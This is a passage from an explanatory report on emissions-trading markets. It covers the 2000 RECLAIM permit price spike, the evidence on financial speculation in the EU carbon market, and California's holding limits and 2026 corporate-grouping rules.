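In fact, power plants burned much more. About 60% of California's gas-fired units were in the district, and owners restarted old boilers without pollution controls when electricity imports fell sharply. High electricity prices also made permits very valuable to them. Suppose electricity sold for $160 per megawatt-hour and a plant spent $60 on fuel and other running costs. Its owner could break even paying $20 per permit if the plant emitted 5 pounds per megawatt-hour, or $100 if it emitted 1 pound. A metalworks buying permits in the same market had no such income.

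Market power in electricity could have raised the price of permits without anyone manipulating the permit market. Companies that pushed up electricity prices could justify paying more for permits to run the plants they did use.

Pollution controls would have been far cheaper than permits. South Coast AQMD estimated that fitting controls to about 120 pieces of equipment would cut emissions by about 4,560 tons a year, more than the shortfall, for $14.9 million a year. That is about $3,300 a ton, less than a tenth of the permit price in 2000. But a firm that ordered controls in June 2000 was unlikely to have them running before its permits expired. Seventeen projects to clean up power-plant boilers, which the regulator expected to cut emissions by 2,670 tons a year, were not due to start operating until 2001.

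The regulator had warned members before the shortage that emissions would soon catch up with allocations, according to EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), which drew on interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government, brokerages and environmental groups. Most members did nothing in advance. Moore (2011) quotes an April 2001 newspaper report that businesses had eliminated only 4,144 of the roughly 13,000 tons a year that the programme was meant to remove in its first ten years.

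The ban on banking made matters worse. Members left permits for about 16,000 tons unused in 1994 alone, roughly four times the shortfall they faced in 2000. If they had been able to save those permits, the price would probably have risen earlier and more gradually, and firms would have had a reason to install controls sooner. But using the saved permits would have made the air dirtier in 2000.

Outside speculators held too few permits to have caused the shortage. In January 2001, brokers and other non-members of the programme held about 4% of that year's permits.

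Kolstad and Wolak argue that the permit market was so thin that a power company could have brought prices back to their old level by selling a large part of its allocation. This is hard to believe, because power plants as a group had received permits for only about 2,360 tons in 2000, far less than the gap that already existed at 1999 emission levels. Any plant that sold its permits would also have had to shut down or buy others.

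Some firms may have held permits back. Montero reports that Holland and Moore (2008), in *When to Pollute, When to Abate?*, compared firms' use of permits with what theory predicts for a perfectly competitive market. Firms did use the two overlapping cycles to shift permits over time, as the theory predicts, but some held too many. Holland and Moore did not explain why, and Montero speculates that market power may have contributed. South Coast AQMD's report gives a more ordinary explanation, that many firms kept a few spare permits in case an audit found that they had under-reported their emissions.

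The shortage of permits explains most of the price spike better than manipulation does. In Kolstad and Wolak's account, power companies could overpay for permits without raising the price for other buyers. If so, manipulation might explain the extra quarter or third that some companies paid, but not the roughly tenfold rise that all buyers faced. Kolstad and Wolak's evidence on bids still makes it plausible that some companies used expensive permits to justify even higher electricity prices.

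### How the regulator responded

RECLAIM had no price ceiling. If the average price went above $15,000 a ton, the rules required the regulator to review the programme and propose changes, but provided no extra permits. Firms were already short of permits by the time the price passed that level.

From May 2000 the regulator offered agreements to individual firms that could not cover their emissions. Under an agreement, a firm installed controls quickly, paid a penalty and gave up permits equal to its shortfall from a later year's allocation. The regulator based the penalty on the permit price that the firm could reasonably have foreseen, which was much lower than the price during the spike. Firms other than power companies had to show that they could not afford permits at the current price.

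An advisory committee of more than 100 members then came up with 25 options, from doing nothing to abolishing the market. Staff opposed a temporary price cap for all market participants because it might discourage firms from installing controls and would be hard to enforce. They also opposed giving power plants extra permits.

Instead, they proposed taking power plants of 50 megawatts or more out of the market until at least the end of 2003. These plants could use the permits they already held, but would pay $7.50 for each pound they emitted beyond what those permits covered. The regulator would spend the money on reducing pollution elsewhere, and the plants would have to install controls on a fixed schedule.

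The fee worked like a price ceiling for the power plants. At $7.50 a pound, a plant emitting 5 pounds per megawatt-hour would pay $37.50 per megawatt-hour instead of $105.55. Because the fee was publicly known, it was also harder to justify a high electricity bid by citing a privately negotiated permit price.

Governor Gray Davis declared a state of emergency over electricity supplies on 17 January 2001. On 6 February South Coast AQMD issued emergency orders that made large power plants pay fees for emissions above their allocations. Rule changes later that year restricted the plants' trading and let some small firms that depended on buying permits pay into a fund instead. They also required firms to register trades promptly and report forward contracts, and South Coast AQMD began posting information about trades. EPA suggested also giving permits serial numbers so that officials could track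 them between owners.

In a later presentation, Coy, an official at the regulator, listed lower power-plant emissions and lower permit prices among the effects of these changes. The new rules were not the only cause, because power companies had ordered many of the new controls before the rules took effect.

### RECLAIM since the crisis

By late 2004, nitrogen oxide permits were selling for less than $1 a pound, according to South Coast AQMD (2005). By then the regulator had proposed letting power plants back into the market. In January 2005 it adopted further cuts in allocations that would lower the cap by 7.7 tons a day by 2011.

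The programme never fully recovered its reputation. Critics complained that refineries could keep buying permits instead of installing readily available controls. In March 2017 the regulator's board voted seven to six to replace the market as soon as practicable with ordinary limits on each source of pollution, according to Los Angeles Times' *Southern California regulators approve smog plan with tougher refinery rules* (2017). A state law also required firms in the programme to install better controls on a faster schedule.

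The market was still running at the end of the 2024 compliance year, when it had 220 members, according to South Coast AQMD's *Hybrid Stationary Source Committee Meeting* (2026). Members emitted 4,258 tons of nitrogen oxides, while the supply of permits covered 5,292 tons, and 96% of members held enough permits to cover their emissions.

Permits are nonetheless expensive again. In 2025, a permit for that year cost an average of $12,950 a ton and one for 2026 cost $37,000, or $18.50 a pound. The latter price is not far below the average during the 2000 spike, before adjusting for inflation. Prices have been above the old $15,000 trigger since 2021. The board reviewed the programme in 2022 and decided not to change it, and in February 2026 staff recommended no further action. A separate threshold in state law, which rises with inflation, stood at $58,802.

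A high price for 2026 permits is compatible with a 20% surplus in 2024. The regulator has been reducing allocations, firms may expect a shortage, and many probably still keep spare permits in case of an audit. Some holders could also be withholding permits to raise the price. Market-wide figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

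## Do financial speculators distort carbon prices?

In Los Angeles, brokers and other outsiders held too few permits to have caused the shortage. In the EU carbon market, by contrast, banks, investment firms and funds did more than three-quarters of the trading in 2025, and several governments want the carbon price protected from speculation. Whether their concern is justified depends partly on the type of firm, because most banks in this market are not betting on the price.

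### What banks and funds do

Suppose a permit costs €80 in January and a bank can borrow until December at a total cost of 2%. The bank buys a permit at auction with borrowed money and sells a cement maker a December futures contract at €82.25. In December it delivers the permit, collects €82.25, repays €81.60 and keeps 65 cents. It earns this whether permits are then trading at €60 or €100, so it has no reason to push the price up. The cement maker has fixed the price of its permit and kept its cash until December.

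A fund that buys the same contract is betting that the price will rise. It gains €7.75 a tonne if the price reaches €90 by December and loses €18.25 if it falls to €64. The fund only has to put down a deposit, and it can sell the contract before delivery. It can also buy a call option, which is the right to buy a futures contract at a set price. Options made up almost 45% of funds' trading in 2025, according to ESMA.

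A fund can affect the supply of permits without owning any. If a bank sells it a futures contract, the bank will usually buy permits to be sure of delivering, and nobody else can use them until delivery. In 2025, funds had on average bought 48,000 more contracts than they had sold, equivalent to 48 million permits, or about 5% of the unused permits in circulation.

### Why ten bidders can buy most of the permits

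Ten bidders bought almost 90% of the permits auctioned in 2025. They would have a great deal of power if they could all keep what they bought, but the auction figures do not show which of them could. Suppose one is a bank that bought 60 million permits and had already sold futures for 60 million. If it held its permits back, it would have to buy others to meet its contracts, at a price it had just pushed up. A bidder with 60 million permits and no such commitments could withhold them.

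Financial firms bought 46% of the auctioned permits, and compliance entities bought 23%. The other 31% went to non-financial firms with no emissions of their own, often the trading arms of polluting groups.

Bidders also face some competition. An average of 24 took part in each auction, and together they bid for 68% more permits than were for sale. A bidder that offered less than it thought the permits were worth would have risked losing them to the others.

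The big bidders may still have market power. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many permits each one held beyond what it had promised to deliver. This would require matching accounts in the Union Registry with futures positions, but many registry accounts lack the standard code that identifies a firm in financial data. ESMA has raised this problem in three successive annual reports and now wants the code to be compulsory for all trading accounts.

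In 2025, banks and investment firms held 58% of positions in the futures and options market and investment funds held 9%, counting both contracts bought and contracts sold. There were 111 banks and investment firms and 425 funds, so the average bank or investment firm held about 25 times as much as the average fund. But many of the banks' positions mirror their customers' purchases, so the funds' smaller share may matter more for the price.

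### Polluters that cannot afford to hedge

Hedging means reducing an existing risk, as the cement maker does when it fixes its price. In *Cap and Trade with Imperfect Hedging*, Biais, Hombert and colleagues (2026) studied how polluters in the EU market hedge. At the end of 2020, polluters held about 1.5 billion permits and had bought futures for another billion, together enough to cover about two years of emissions. Financial firms had sold roughly as many futures as polluters had bought, and held roughly as many permits as they had promised to deliver.

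The risk is large for many firms. At €50 a permit, the average firm in the study would spend 40% of its pre-tax profit to cover all its emissions.

The study followed 966 polluting firms from 2014 to 2020 and found that those with less equity stored fewer permits as a hedge and relied more on futures, which do not require the full price upfront. When a firm's equity was lower by 24% of its total assets, a typical difference between firms, its stored permits were lower by 29% of a year's emissions and it bought permits about 12 days later on average.

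Biais and colleagues explain this with a model in which the future cap may turn out to be tight or loose. A tight cap makes permits expensive and limits production, so polluters want insurance against one, and financial firms are willing to sell it. But either side can break its promises and keep a fraction of its assets. If that fraction is 30%, a firm can credibly promise no more than 70% of what it has. The two sides therefore trade less insurance than they would like, and polluters remain partly exposed to the risk of a tight cap.

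The same limit makes permits cheaper than futures. A firm that borrows €80 to buy a permit can use the permit as collateral for only €56. It has to back the other €24 with other assets, and a financially weak firm has few to spare. After adjusting for interest, December futures cost about 0.8% more than permits at the start of the year, which gave the bank its 65 cents.

If banks had unlimited funds, they would compete for this easy profit until it disappeared. The profit persists, which suggests the market has too little bank finance rather than too much, and restrictions on banks would probably make futures more expensive. The evidence on individual firms is weaker because it consists of correlations, and firms with little capital may also buy late because they are badly managed. These data also end before the large price rise of 2021.

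AFME, the European banks' trade association, argues in *Limiting the role of financial firms in the EU ETS* that without financial firms, small companies would have to buy permits at auction and pay the full price at once, and some might not find anyone to sell them protection against a price rise. It also claims that selling futures to these companies has no effect on the permit price, because banks buy permits to cover the futures they sell. That claim seems too strong. If a cement maker that buys a future would otherwise have waited until the deadline to buy permits, the bank's purchase brings demand forward and raises the price today.

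### Betting on future scarcity

Raising today's price can be useful. In the earlier example with 14 permits this year and 6 next year, saving about 3.5 of them raised this year's price to €4.76 but made the cap cheaper to meet. If the firms lacked the cash or foresight to save permits, a fund could do it for them and make a profit.

But suppose the fund saves the permits and the government then loosens the cap, issuing 14 permits next year instead of 6. The saved permits bring next year's supply to about 17.5, and the price falls to €1.24. The fund loses about €3.50 on each permit. The firms have made expensive cuts this year that turned out to be unnecessary. The total abatement cost is about €24, compared with about €17 if nobody had saved permits.

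Speculation can therefore lower or raise the cost of meeting a cap, depending on how well speculators predict what the government will do. It can be especially harmful if they copy one another or buy only because the price has been rising. Their purchases then push the price up further and attract more buyers, until some try to sell.

The economists Simon Quemin and Michael Pahle have done the most to explain how speculation might distort prices in the EU carbon market. In *Financials threaten to undermine the functioning of emissions markets* (2023), they accept that financial firms perform several necessary functions but warn that excessive speculation could undermine the market. *Climate policy* (2021), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's announcement of an earlier version of the work, lists the dangers as excessive price swings, bubbles and large funds stockpiling permits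 to influence the price. Pahle also thought some critics of speculation were exaggerating the risk because they disliked high carbon prices, while other people played it down for political or financial reasons.

### How much speculation is too much?

Quemin and Pahle wanted to give regulators a set of warning signs. They sorted traders by motive and separated useful activity, such as selling futures to polluters, from potentially harmful activity. They also proposed comparing the carbon market with other commodity markets, where regulators have more experience judging what is normal.

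In *Is designing environmental markets as financial markets a good thing?*, Quemin and Pahle (2020) found that speculators mostly used the futures contract expiring in the current year. Several measures pointed to more speculation, especially in 2018, when the EU reformed the market. The number of new financial participants, mainly funds, more than tripled in the three years to late 2021.

They also divided the market's surplus into active permits and dormant ones, a split that affects how easily a buyer could corner the market. If a billion permits are unused but their owners never trade 800 million of them, a buyer has to absorb only the other 200 million before firms run short. Quemin and Pahle concluded that the market would become more vulnerable to speculation, and in 2020 they called for curbs as well as warning systems.

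However, more speculation does not necessarily distort the price. A permit cost about €8 at the start of 2018 and about €100 in February 2023. Some funds bought in 2018 because they expected the reform to make permits scarce, and they were right.

A common way to measure excess speculation comes from the economist Holbrook Working, who proposed it in 1960. Suppose polluters have bought 100 futures contracts and sold 20. Speculators need to sell them 80 more than they buy. If speculators have in fact sold 110 and bought 30, the 30 they bought are more than polluters needed. Working's index divides that excess by all the polluters' positions and adds 1:

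*T* = 1 + 30/(100 + 20) = 1.25.

An index of 1 would mean that speculators took only the positions needed to offset those of hedgers. According to figures in Mansanet-Bataller, Palao and Pardo's *The Role of Trader Positions in Carbon Market Forecasting* (2025), non-financial firms held 80.7% of contracts bought and 16.8% of contracts sold in the EU market from 2018 to 2023. If these firms are counted as the hedgers and all financial firms as speculators, the index is about 1.2.

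Whether a firm is classed as financial doesn't reliably show whether it is speculating. A bank that buys one contract and sells another to a customer isn't speculating, while a commodity trader with no emissions may well be, although ESMA usually classes it as non-financial. The index is therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for judging whether there is too much speculation.

Ampudia, Bua and colleagues (2022) used a speculation index in their study for the European Central Bank, *The role of speculation during the recent increase in EU emissions allowance prices*. They found that speculation had risen slightly since early 2019 but was still moderate, and well below its level in the market's earlier phases. They saw little tangible evidence that it had increased markedly while the price rose from under €10 to over €90.

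### Do funds' positions predict prices?

A more direct test is whether prices move after funds change their positions. Mansanet-Bataller and colleagues ran this test using 306 weekly reports from the main exchange, from January 2018 to December 2023. They found that the recent positions of funds, or of any other group, did not help to predict a week's price change once they had allowed for earlier price changes.

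Funds did not seem to chase rising prices either. Only polluters and other non-financial firms tended to buy after a rise, and the evidence for that was weak. Price swings grew in the two weeks after these firms bought more futures and banks sold more. Changes in funds' positions had no significant effect on the size of price swings.

These results count against the simplest version of the complaint about funds, but weekly data can miss effects that occur within a week. If a fund buys on Monday morning and the price jumps by lunchtime, both changes appear in the same week's figures. Funds tended to hold more contracts in weeks when the price rose, but the link was weak and could run in either direction.

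The study also compared each week's positions with the average price change from then until the December contract expired. In four of the six years, prices tended to rise more when funds had bought more. Funds may have been good at predicting prices, or their buying may have pushed prices up. The weekly data also provide less evidence than the number of weeks suggests, because all the price changes in a given year are measured to the same final price.

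Mansanet-Bataller and colleagues argue that financial firms could be driving prices up only if they were mostly buying futures, whereas they mostly sell them. Banks do mostly sell futures, but they also buy permits to cover those sales. The argument also depends on treating financial firms as one group, although funds can be buying futures while banks sell.

Rüdiger Kiesel (2026) reached a different preliminary result in *Analysing the Role of Hedgers and Speculators in the EU ETS*, finding that banks traded mainly with polluters, which helped the polluters hedge over long periods. Funds were more active in short-term trading, and early evidence suggested that they influenced short-term prices.

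The two findings could both be true if funds move the price for a few days without changing its longer path. A summary of earlier research in *Uncovering Drivers of EU Carbon Futures with Bayesian Networks* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that speculation matters little for long-term trends but a good deal for short-term swings. The paper also mentions a study that found seven speculative bubbles between 2017 and 2022, most of them following regulatory announcements. That timing leaves some doubt about whether they were bubbles, because a permit is worth more when the government announces a tighter cap. To identify a bubble, one has to know how much of the price rise the tighter cap justifies.

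### The price peak of January 2026

The most recent rise and fall in the permit price shows how hard it is to separate speculation from news. The price was €81 in February 2025 and dropped below €60 in April, when American tariff announcements also hit other markets. It recovered and climbed through the second half of the year, reaching €90 in January 2026. By March it had fallen 29%, to €64.

Funds' positions moved with the price. In 2024 they had on average sold 14,000 more contracts than they had bought. Their net long position reached a record in late 2025, and they cut it sharply in early 2026.

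ESMA attributes the rise mainly to expectations of a tighter cap and smaller auctions in 2026. But traders already knew about much of that reduction, because the EU had brought permits forward from later years to raise money for its energy programme, leaving fewer from 2026. If everyone had planned ahead, the price should have reflected this earlier. Either traders changed their minds about how scarce permits would be, or new buyers became willing to hold them, and record buying by funds is consistent with both.

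Several news events contributed to the fall. S&P Global reported that in February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the system should be revised or postponed, then softened his position. The Czech Republic, Poland and four other countries complained that carbon prices were hurting European industry, according to Insurance Journal's *EU to Soften Emissions Curbs on Companies in Flagship Market* (2026). On 19 March EU leaders asked the Commission for a review to make the price less volatile. ESMA also points to conflict in the Middle East, which drove up energy prices.

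Anyone who expected a looser cap had reason to sell permits, and polluters had reason to put off buying them. The price would probably have fallen without funds, but their selling may have made it fall faster or further. By 17 July, after the Commission had published its proposal, the price was back to about €79. Traders may have overreacted in March, or the proposal may have loosened the cap less than they had feared.

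Better evidence would come from cases where funds had to trade for reasons unrelated to carbon, such as investors withdrawing their money. If the price fell when the funds sold and soon recovered, they would have distorted it. Market-wide totals like ESMA's cannot show whether this happened.

### The dispute over restrictions

Politicians have been arguing about speculators since carbon prices rose in 2021, when Spain and Poland called for an investigation. ESMA reported in March 2022 that it had found no significant abnormalities. Members of the European Parliament still tried to restrict speculation, and GlobalCapital's *EU emissions market threatened by speculation ban* describes how AFME led a protest against the plan. The ban did not become law, but a 2023 directive made ESMA responsible for monitoring the market regularly.

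The issue returned in July 2026, when Poland organised a coalition with Italy, Greece, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Cyprus. Kosc (2026), in *Poland builds EU coalition to push ETS reform*, notes that the ten countries together could block changes to the system. In a joint statement, they asked for a carbon price "predictable and immune to speculation", according to S&P Global. Walsroder Zeitung's *Handel mit CO₂-Emissionen* (2026) reported that in the same month VKU, the association of German municipal utilities, demanded action against speculation in permits for heating and motor fuel. Those permits are separate from the ones that power stations and factories use.

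In its report that July, ESMA again found no significant problem with the market's integrity, and it recommended identifying account holders better rather than limiting financial firms. Investors had argued in June that the EU should develop the market without diluting it, according to Euronews' *'Europe should evolve its carbon market, not dilute it,' investors say* (2026). The Commission's proposal addressed price stability by slowing the rate at which the Market Stability Reserve takes permits out of auctions.

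A ban on all financial firms would remove the banks that sell futures to polluters, and the polluters with the least capital would probably suffer most. A ban on funds alone would do less damage, but it might not stop much speculation, because banks and commodity traders can also bet on prices. Commodity traders handled 778 million tonnes' worth of trades in 2025.

The fear that speculators will make the market lose its political support is harder to test. Speculation gives critics an argument, but the governments that want reform have complained mostly about the price of permits and how fast the cap is falling. Krzysztof Bolesta, Poland's deputy climate minister, warned in February that some industries might not survive until 2030 if nothing changed. EU leaders want to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027, and by mid-November 2026 negotiators were already weakening it, according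 to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). Restricting funds would not address Bolesta's complaint, because permits would still become more expensive as the cap fell.

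## How do limits on holdings and purchases work?

The European dispute over speculators is about who should be allowed to trade. California lets banks, funds and private individuals trade its carbon permits if they meet certain conditions, but it limits how many each can own. IETA's *Business brief California ETS* (2025), a guide from an emissions-trading business group, describes limits on how many permits an owner can hold and how many a bidder can buy at auction.

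### The holding limit

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) has linked its market with Québec's, so firms in either place can use permits from both. An owner's holding limit depends on the combined budget, meaning the number of permits the two governments issue for the year:

holding limit = 10% of the first 25 million permits + 2.5% of the rest.

The budget for 2026 is 303.08 million permits, so the limit is 9.452 million. That is 10% of the first 25 million (2.5 million) plus 2.5% of the other 278.08 million (6.952 million). CARB's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which its staff proposed changes to the market, gives the same figure. At that limit, about 32 separate owners would be needed to hold a whole year's permits.

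The limit falls as the budget falls. In 2026 CARB decided to remove about 118 million permits from California's budgets for 2027 to 2030, which will lower the limit faster than before. These figures assume that Québec does not change its own budgets:

| Year | Budget (millions) | Limit under the old budgets (millions) | Limit under the new budgets (millions) | New limit as a share of the budget |
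|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 303.08 | 9.45 | 9.45 | 3.1% |
| 2027 | 273.44 | 9.09 | 8.71 | 3.2% |
| 2028 | 247.41 | 8.72 | 8.06 | 3.3% |
| 2029 | 224.17 | 8.36 | 7.48 | 3.3% |
| 2030 | 202.94 | 7.99 | 6.95 | 3.4% |

California's permits never expire, so a limit on each year's purchases alone would let a buyer build up a large stock over time. The holding limit prevents this because it covers permits for the current year and all earlier years together. An owner already at the limit cannot add to its stock the following year and has to sell some of it.

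CARB enforces the limit mainly by refusing to record a transfer that would put the buyer over it. The limit applies to permits but not to futures contracts, so a fund can bet on the price of more permits than it is allowed to own, as long as taking delivery doesn't put it over the limit.

A limit based on the budget gives the least protection against a corner when there are few spare permits. In the earlier example, 110 permits existed and firms had to surrender 100. A trader limited to 3.1% of the supply could hold only 3.4 permits, and the other firms could manage without them. If only 102 permits existed, the trader could hold about 3.2, and the other firms would be roughly one permit short.

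### Room for polluters

Large polluters need to hold more permits than the limit allows. Firms in California surrender permits for 30% of each year's emissions the following year, and the rest after a compliance period that has usually lasted three years. A company that emits 10 million tonnes a year would owe 24 million permits at the final deadline: 10 million for the last year and 7 million for each of the two years before. It could not save that many under a limit of 9.45 million.

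CARB therefore exempts from the holding limit some of the permits that a polluter puts in its compliance account, from which it cannot sell them. For a company that has been in the market since before 2017, the exemption starts with all the reported emissions for which it still owes permits. CARB then adds the oldest year's emissions a second time and subtracts any annual surrenders already due. A newer company starts with twice its first year's emissions. In both cases, the exemption grows each November as new emissions figures come in and shrinks when the company surrenders permits. If a company's emissions are steady, the exemption roughly covers the permits it will owe at the final deadline.

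A company with an exemption can hold the exempt amount plus the ordinary limit. Traders with no emissions get no exemption, so a big refiner can own several times as many permits as a big fund. The 2014 study of California's market found that the exemption could also let a fuel supplier lock away permits that other firms needed.

### Permits for later years

California also sells permits for future years. CARB sets a separate holding limit for each of those years, applying the same formula to that year's budget. In 2026 a trader could in principle hold 9.45 million current permits, plus 8.71 million for 2027 and 8.06 million for 2028. The later permits would not help the trader corner the 2026 market, because firms cannot use them yet.

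On 1 January the 2027 permits become current and count toward the same limit as all the older ones. A trader that had reached both limits would then own 18.16 million current permits, when the limit is 8.71 million. It would have five business days to get rid of the extra 9.45 million before CARB could auction them. The separate limits let traders buy early without building up a large stock of usable permits.

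### Limits on auction purchases

CARB's *Final Regulation Order*, the text of the amended rules, limits a polluter or an electric utility to 25% of the permits at an auction and a trader with no emissions to 4%. If CARB offers 50 million permits, a refinery can buy up to 12.5 million and a fund up to 2 million. A fund that bought its maximum at four such auctions in a year would have 8 million permits, which is below the holding limit.

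An oil company and its subsidiaries can together buy up to 25%, but the members of the group without emissions can buy only 4% between them, so the company cannot get around the 4% limit by bidding through a trading subsidiary. CARB also rejects any bid that would take the buyer over its holding limit.

Stricter limits for traders than for polluters fit Liski and Montero's finding that large sellers have more power over the price than large buyers. But a 25% limit still lets four polluters buy all the permits in an auction, and some of them might want extra permits as a way to raise their rivals' costs.

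The purchase limits apply only to auctions. A fund that has bought its 4% can buy more from other traders until it reaches the holding limit.

### Who counts as one owner

CARB treats closely connected firms, which it calls a corporate association group, as one owner. Otherwise, a trader could set up ten companies and get ten holding limits. Two firms belong to the same group if one owns more than 50% of the other or controls more than 50% of its votes. They also do if they have the same parent, or if more than half of their owners, directors or officers are the same.

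These connections can form a chain. If a parent owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of another, all three share a limit, even though the parent's effective stake in the last company is only 36%. The companies can combine their accounts or divide the limit between them. With a 50:30:20 split, for example, they could hold 4.73 million, 2.84 million and 1.89 million permits in 2026.

A stake of more than 20% but no more than 50% does not create a shared limit, although firms must tell CARB about it. An investor could own exactly half of two trading companies, with a different partner in each, and the companies would have separate limits if nothing else connected them. The 2026 amendments make it much easier for other connections to place such companies under a shared limit.

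### Holding permits for someone else

Suppose a fund has reached its limit and asks ten acquaintances to register as traders. It lends each of them the money to buy 9.45 million permits, and they agree to sell only when the fund tells them to. The fund owns no part of their businesses, so the ownership test would not group them with it, but the fund would control about 104 million permits, including its own.

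California bans what it calls beneficial holding, in which a trader holds permits that partly belong to someone else or lets someone else decide when to buy or sell them. The ban does not apply to clearing houses, which handle permits briefly while completing exchange trades, or to members of a group that has disclosed its connections to the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

Ordinary forward sales are still legal because the customer does not control the permits before delivery. A lender can take control of a borrower's permits only after the borrower defaults, since a supposed loan could otherwise be a way of paying someone to hold permits.

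The 2026 amendments spelled out several of these rules. The Coalition for California Climate Ambition's *Comments on Potential Amendments to the Cap-and-Invest Regulation* (2026), a letter on behalf of polluters, project developers and traders, objected that a ban on giving others "any degree of control" could cover ordinary advice and financing. It proposed that CARB ban only agreements that gave someone else authority to direct trades. That rule would be clearer, but it would let a fund influence its acquaintances without giving a formal order.

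CARB also looks for disguised arrangements by checking prices. In the third quarter of 2024, traders transferred about 7.5 million permits without reporting a price and 85 million with a reported price. Firms must now submit the contract and other records when they report a transfer without a price, so that CARB can check that the buyer and seller are independent.

People can retire permits without registering by having a registered trader do it for them. The trader can hold the permits for up to 90 days and retire up to 10,000 a year for each customer. Registered traders face no such limit when they retire their own permits. The holding limit restricts hoarding much more than retirement, because a retired permit no longer counts as a holding. A rich trader could therefore keep buying and retiring permits without ever exceeding the limit.

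### The 2026 amendments

CARB's board approved new grouping rules in May 2026. They took effect on 1 September, according to CARB's page *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). The rules add two ways that firms with no common owner can come to share a limit.

The first concerns people who know several firms' market positions, meaning their current or expected permit holdings and emissions. Suppose a consultant works for two unrelated funds that each own 9 million permits. She knows that one is waiting for a higher price, so she advises the other to wait too. Each fund is within its limit, but together they may behave like one owner with 18 million permits.

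Under the old rules, a shared employee could cause CARB to group two firms, but a shared outside consultant they had disclosed to CARB generally could not. Now anyone who knows both firms' positions can cause CARB to group them, unless the firms qualify for an exemption. The two funds would have to share a limit of 9.45 million permits, so they would need to sell about 8.5 million or stop using the same consultant. The rule refers to "an individual", which leaves some doubt about how it applies to an AI adviser.

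Under the second change, CARB groups firms that hire the same commodity trading advisor, who gives paid advice on futures and similar contracts, or the same commodity pool operator, who runs a fund that trades them. The rule covers advisors and operators registered with the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, even if they don't know how many permits each client owns.

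CARB's staff said they had seen that people with access to several firms' positions could help those firms coordinate, on purpose or by accident. They and the independent market monitor had also found gaps in what firms had to disclose. As the cap falls, a group of a given size controls a larger share of the remaining permits, so coordination becomes more dangerous.

The Coalition for California Climate Ambition replied that CARB had produced no evidence of actual coordination. It pointed out that some people with access to an account are only auditors or administrators. It also argued that federal regulators already police futures advisers, and that CARB should group their clients only if the adviser has the power to trade for them.

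CARB kept the broad rules, which will probably group some firms that have never coordinated. But CARB can easily check whether two firms use the same registered adviser, while it would struggle to prove who made each trading decision.

The rules include two exemptions for firms that share a consultant. If the consultant's only clients are polluters and it cannot log in to the permit register, the clients are exempt without applying. Other firms can apply for an exemption if their consultant has no access to the register and no power to make decisions for them. Each firm must promise that the consultant will keep its position secret, and no firm is exempt unless CARB approves them all. Neither exemption covers firms that share a registered futures adviser. CARB does not group firms merely because a government employee sees their positions as part of the job.

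Firms also have to name their consultants, including lawyers. In a comment reproduced in CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response*, one lawyer warned that a hostile government could use the resulting list to intimidate lawyers and their clients.

### What changed between January and the final rules

CARB's staff estimated in January that the new grouping rules would force firms to sell about 23 million permits, or nearly 8% of the 2026 budget. They expected most of the affected firms to be traders with no emissions. Because such a large sale could disturb the price, they proposed giving firms until the end of 2029 to divide up their shared limits.

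The final deadline is two years earlier. CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text* (2026), which announced the change in April, explained that a long delay might create unwanted incentives in the market. Newer information also suggested that firms would have to sell fewer permits than CARB had feared, towards the low end of its earlier range. The table shows the main differences, which CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026) also summarises:

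| Issue | January proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for dividing a shared limit | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2027 |
| Consultants who work only for polluters | Clients had to apply for an exemption | No application if the consultant cannot log in to the register |
| Newly registered firms | Unclear whether the delay applied | No delay if they join or create a group |

Firms still have to tell CARB about a new connection within 30 days, but they have until the end of 2027 to decide how to share the limit. This gives them time to sell permits, reorganise or change advisers. The deadline falls shortly after 1 November 2027, when polluters have to settle their emissions for 2024 to 2026, so some of the permits that firms sell may reach the market when polluters most need them.

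The falling holding limit will force further sales. CARB's staff estimated that owners would have to sell 22 million permits a year under the new budgets, up from about 14 million under the old ones. Each owner's limit was due to fall by only about 366,000 permits a year under the old budgets, so the 14 million estimate suggests that several dozen owners are at or near the limit.

The environmental group CBE has also challenged the amendments in court. In its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2026), CBE argued that CARB had not properly studied the harm the changes could do, and it objected to what it called subsidies for polluting industries. The petition does not focus on the grouping rules, but CARB adopted them in the same package.

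### Limits in other permit markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, limits purchases but not holdings. A bidder and its affiliates can buy at most 25% of the permits at an auction, whether or not they have any emissions. A fund could therefore buy permits at one auction after another and keep them all.

Washington State's carbon market, which opened in 2023, follows California's more closely and limits holdings as well as auction purchases. Its original law let traders with no emissions buy up to 4% of the permits in an auction, as in California, but limited polluters to 10%, less than California allows.

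The EU has no holding limit and no standing limit on the share of an auction that one bidder can buy. This allowed ten bidders to buy almost 90% of the permits auctioned in 2025. Under California's rules, ten unrelated banks could have bought no more than 40%.

Adopting California's rules in the EU would also make it harder for banks to sell futures to polluters. The EU issued about 1.08 billion permits in 2025, so California's formula would give a holding limit of about 29 million. A bank that had bought 60 million permits to deliver to its customers would hold about twice the limit. An EU limit would do less damage if it exempted permits that a bank had already promised to deliver, but regulators would then need reliable information about each bank's futures.

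China and South Korea have instead limited how many permits a firm can carry over to later years. Under China's 2024 rules for power companies, a company could carry over 10,000 permits plus 1.5 times its net sales of permits. A company with 100,000 spare permits therefore had to sell at least 36,000 to keep the other 64,000.

Linking carry-over to sales puts pressure on companies with large surpluses, which matters in China because a few companies held most of the spare permits. It also makes cornering the market less profitable, because the trader may be unable to save its leftover permits. But the rule affects honest savers just as much, and it can force a company to sell permits it will need in a few years. South Korea has used a similar rule and has since loosened it.

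### A fishery with an ownership cap

In New England's fishery for cod, haddock and other bottom-dwelling fish, a fishing permit includes the right to a share of the catch. Carlos Rafael, a businessman in New Bedford, Massachusetts, bought boats and permits until he had one of the largest fleets in the United States. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to charges that included lying about his catch. When his boats caught fish for which he had little quota, he reported them as haddock or another plentiful species.

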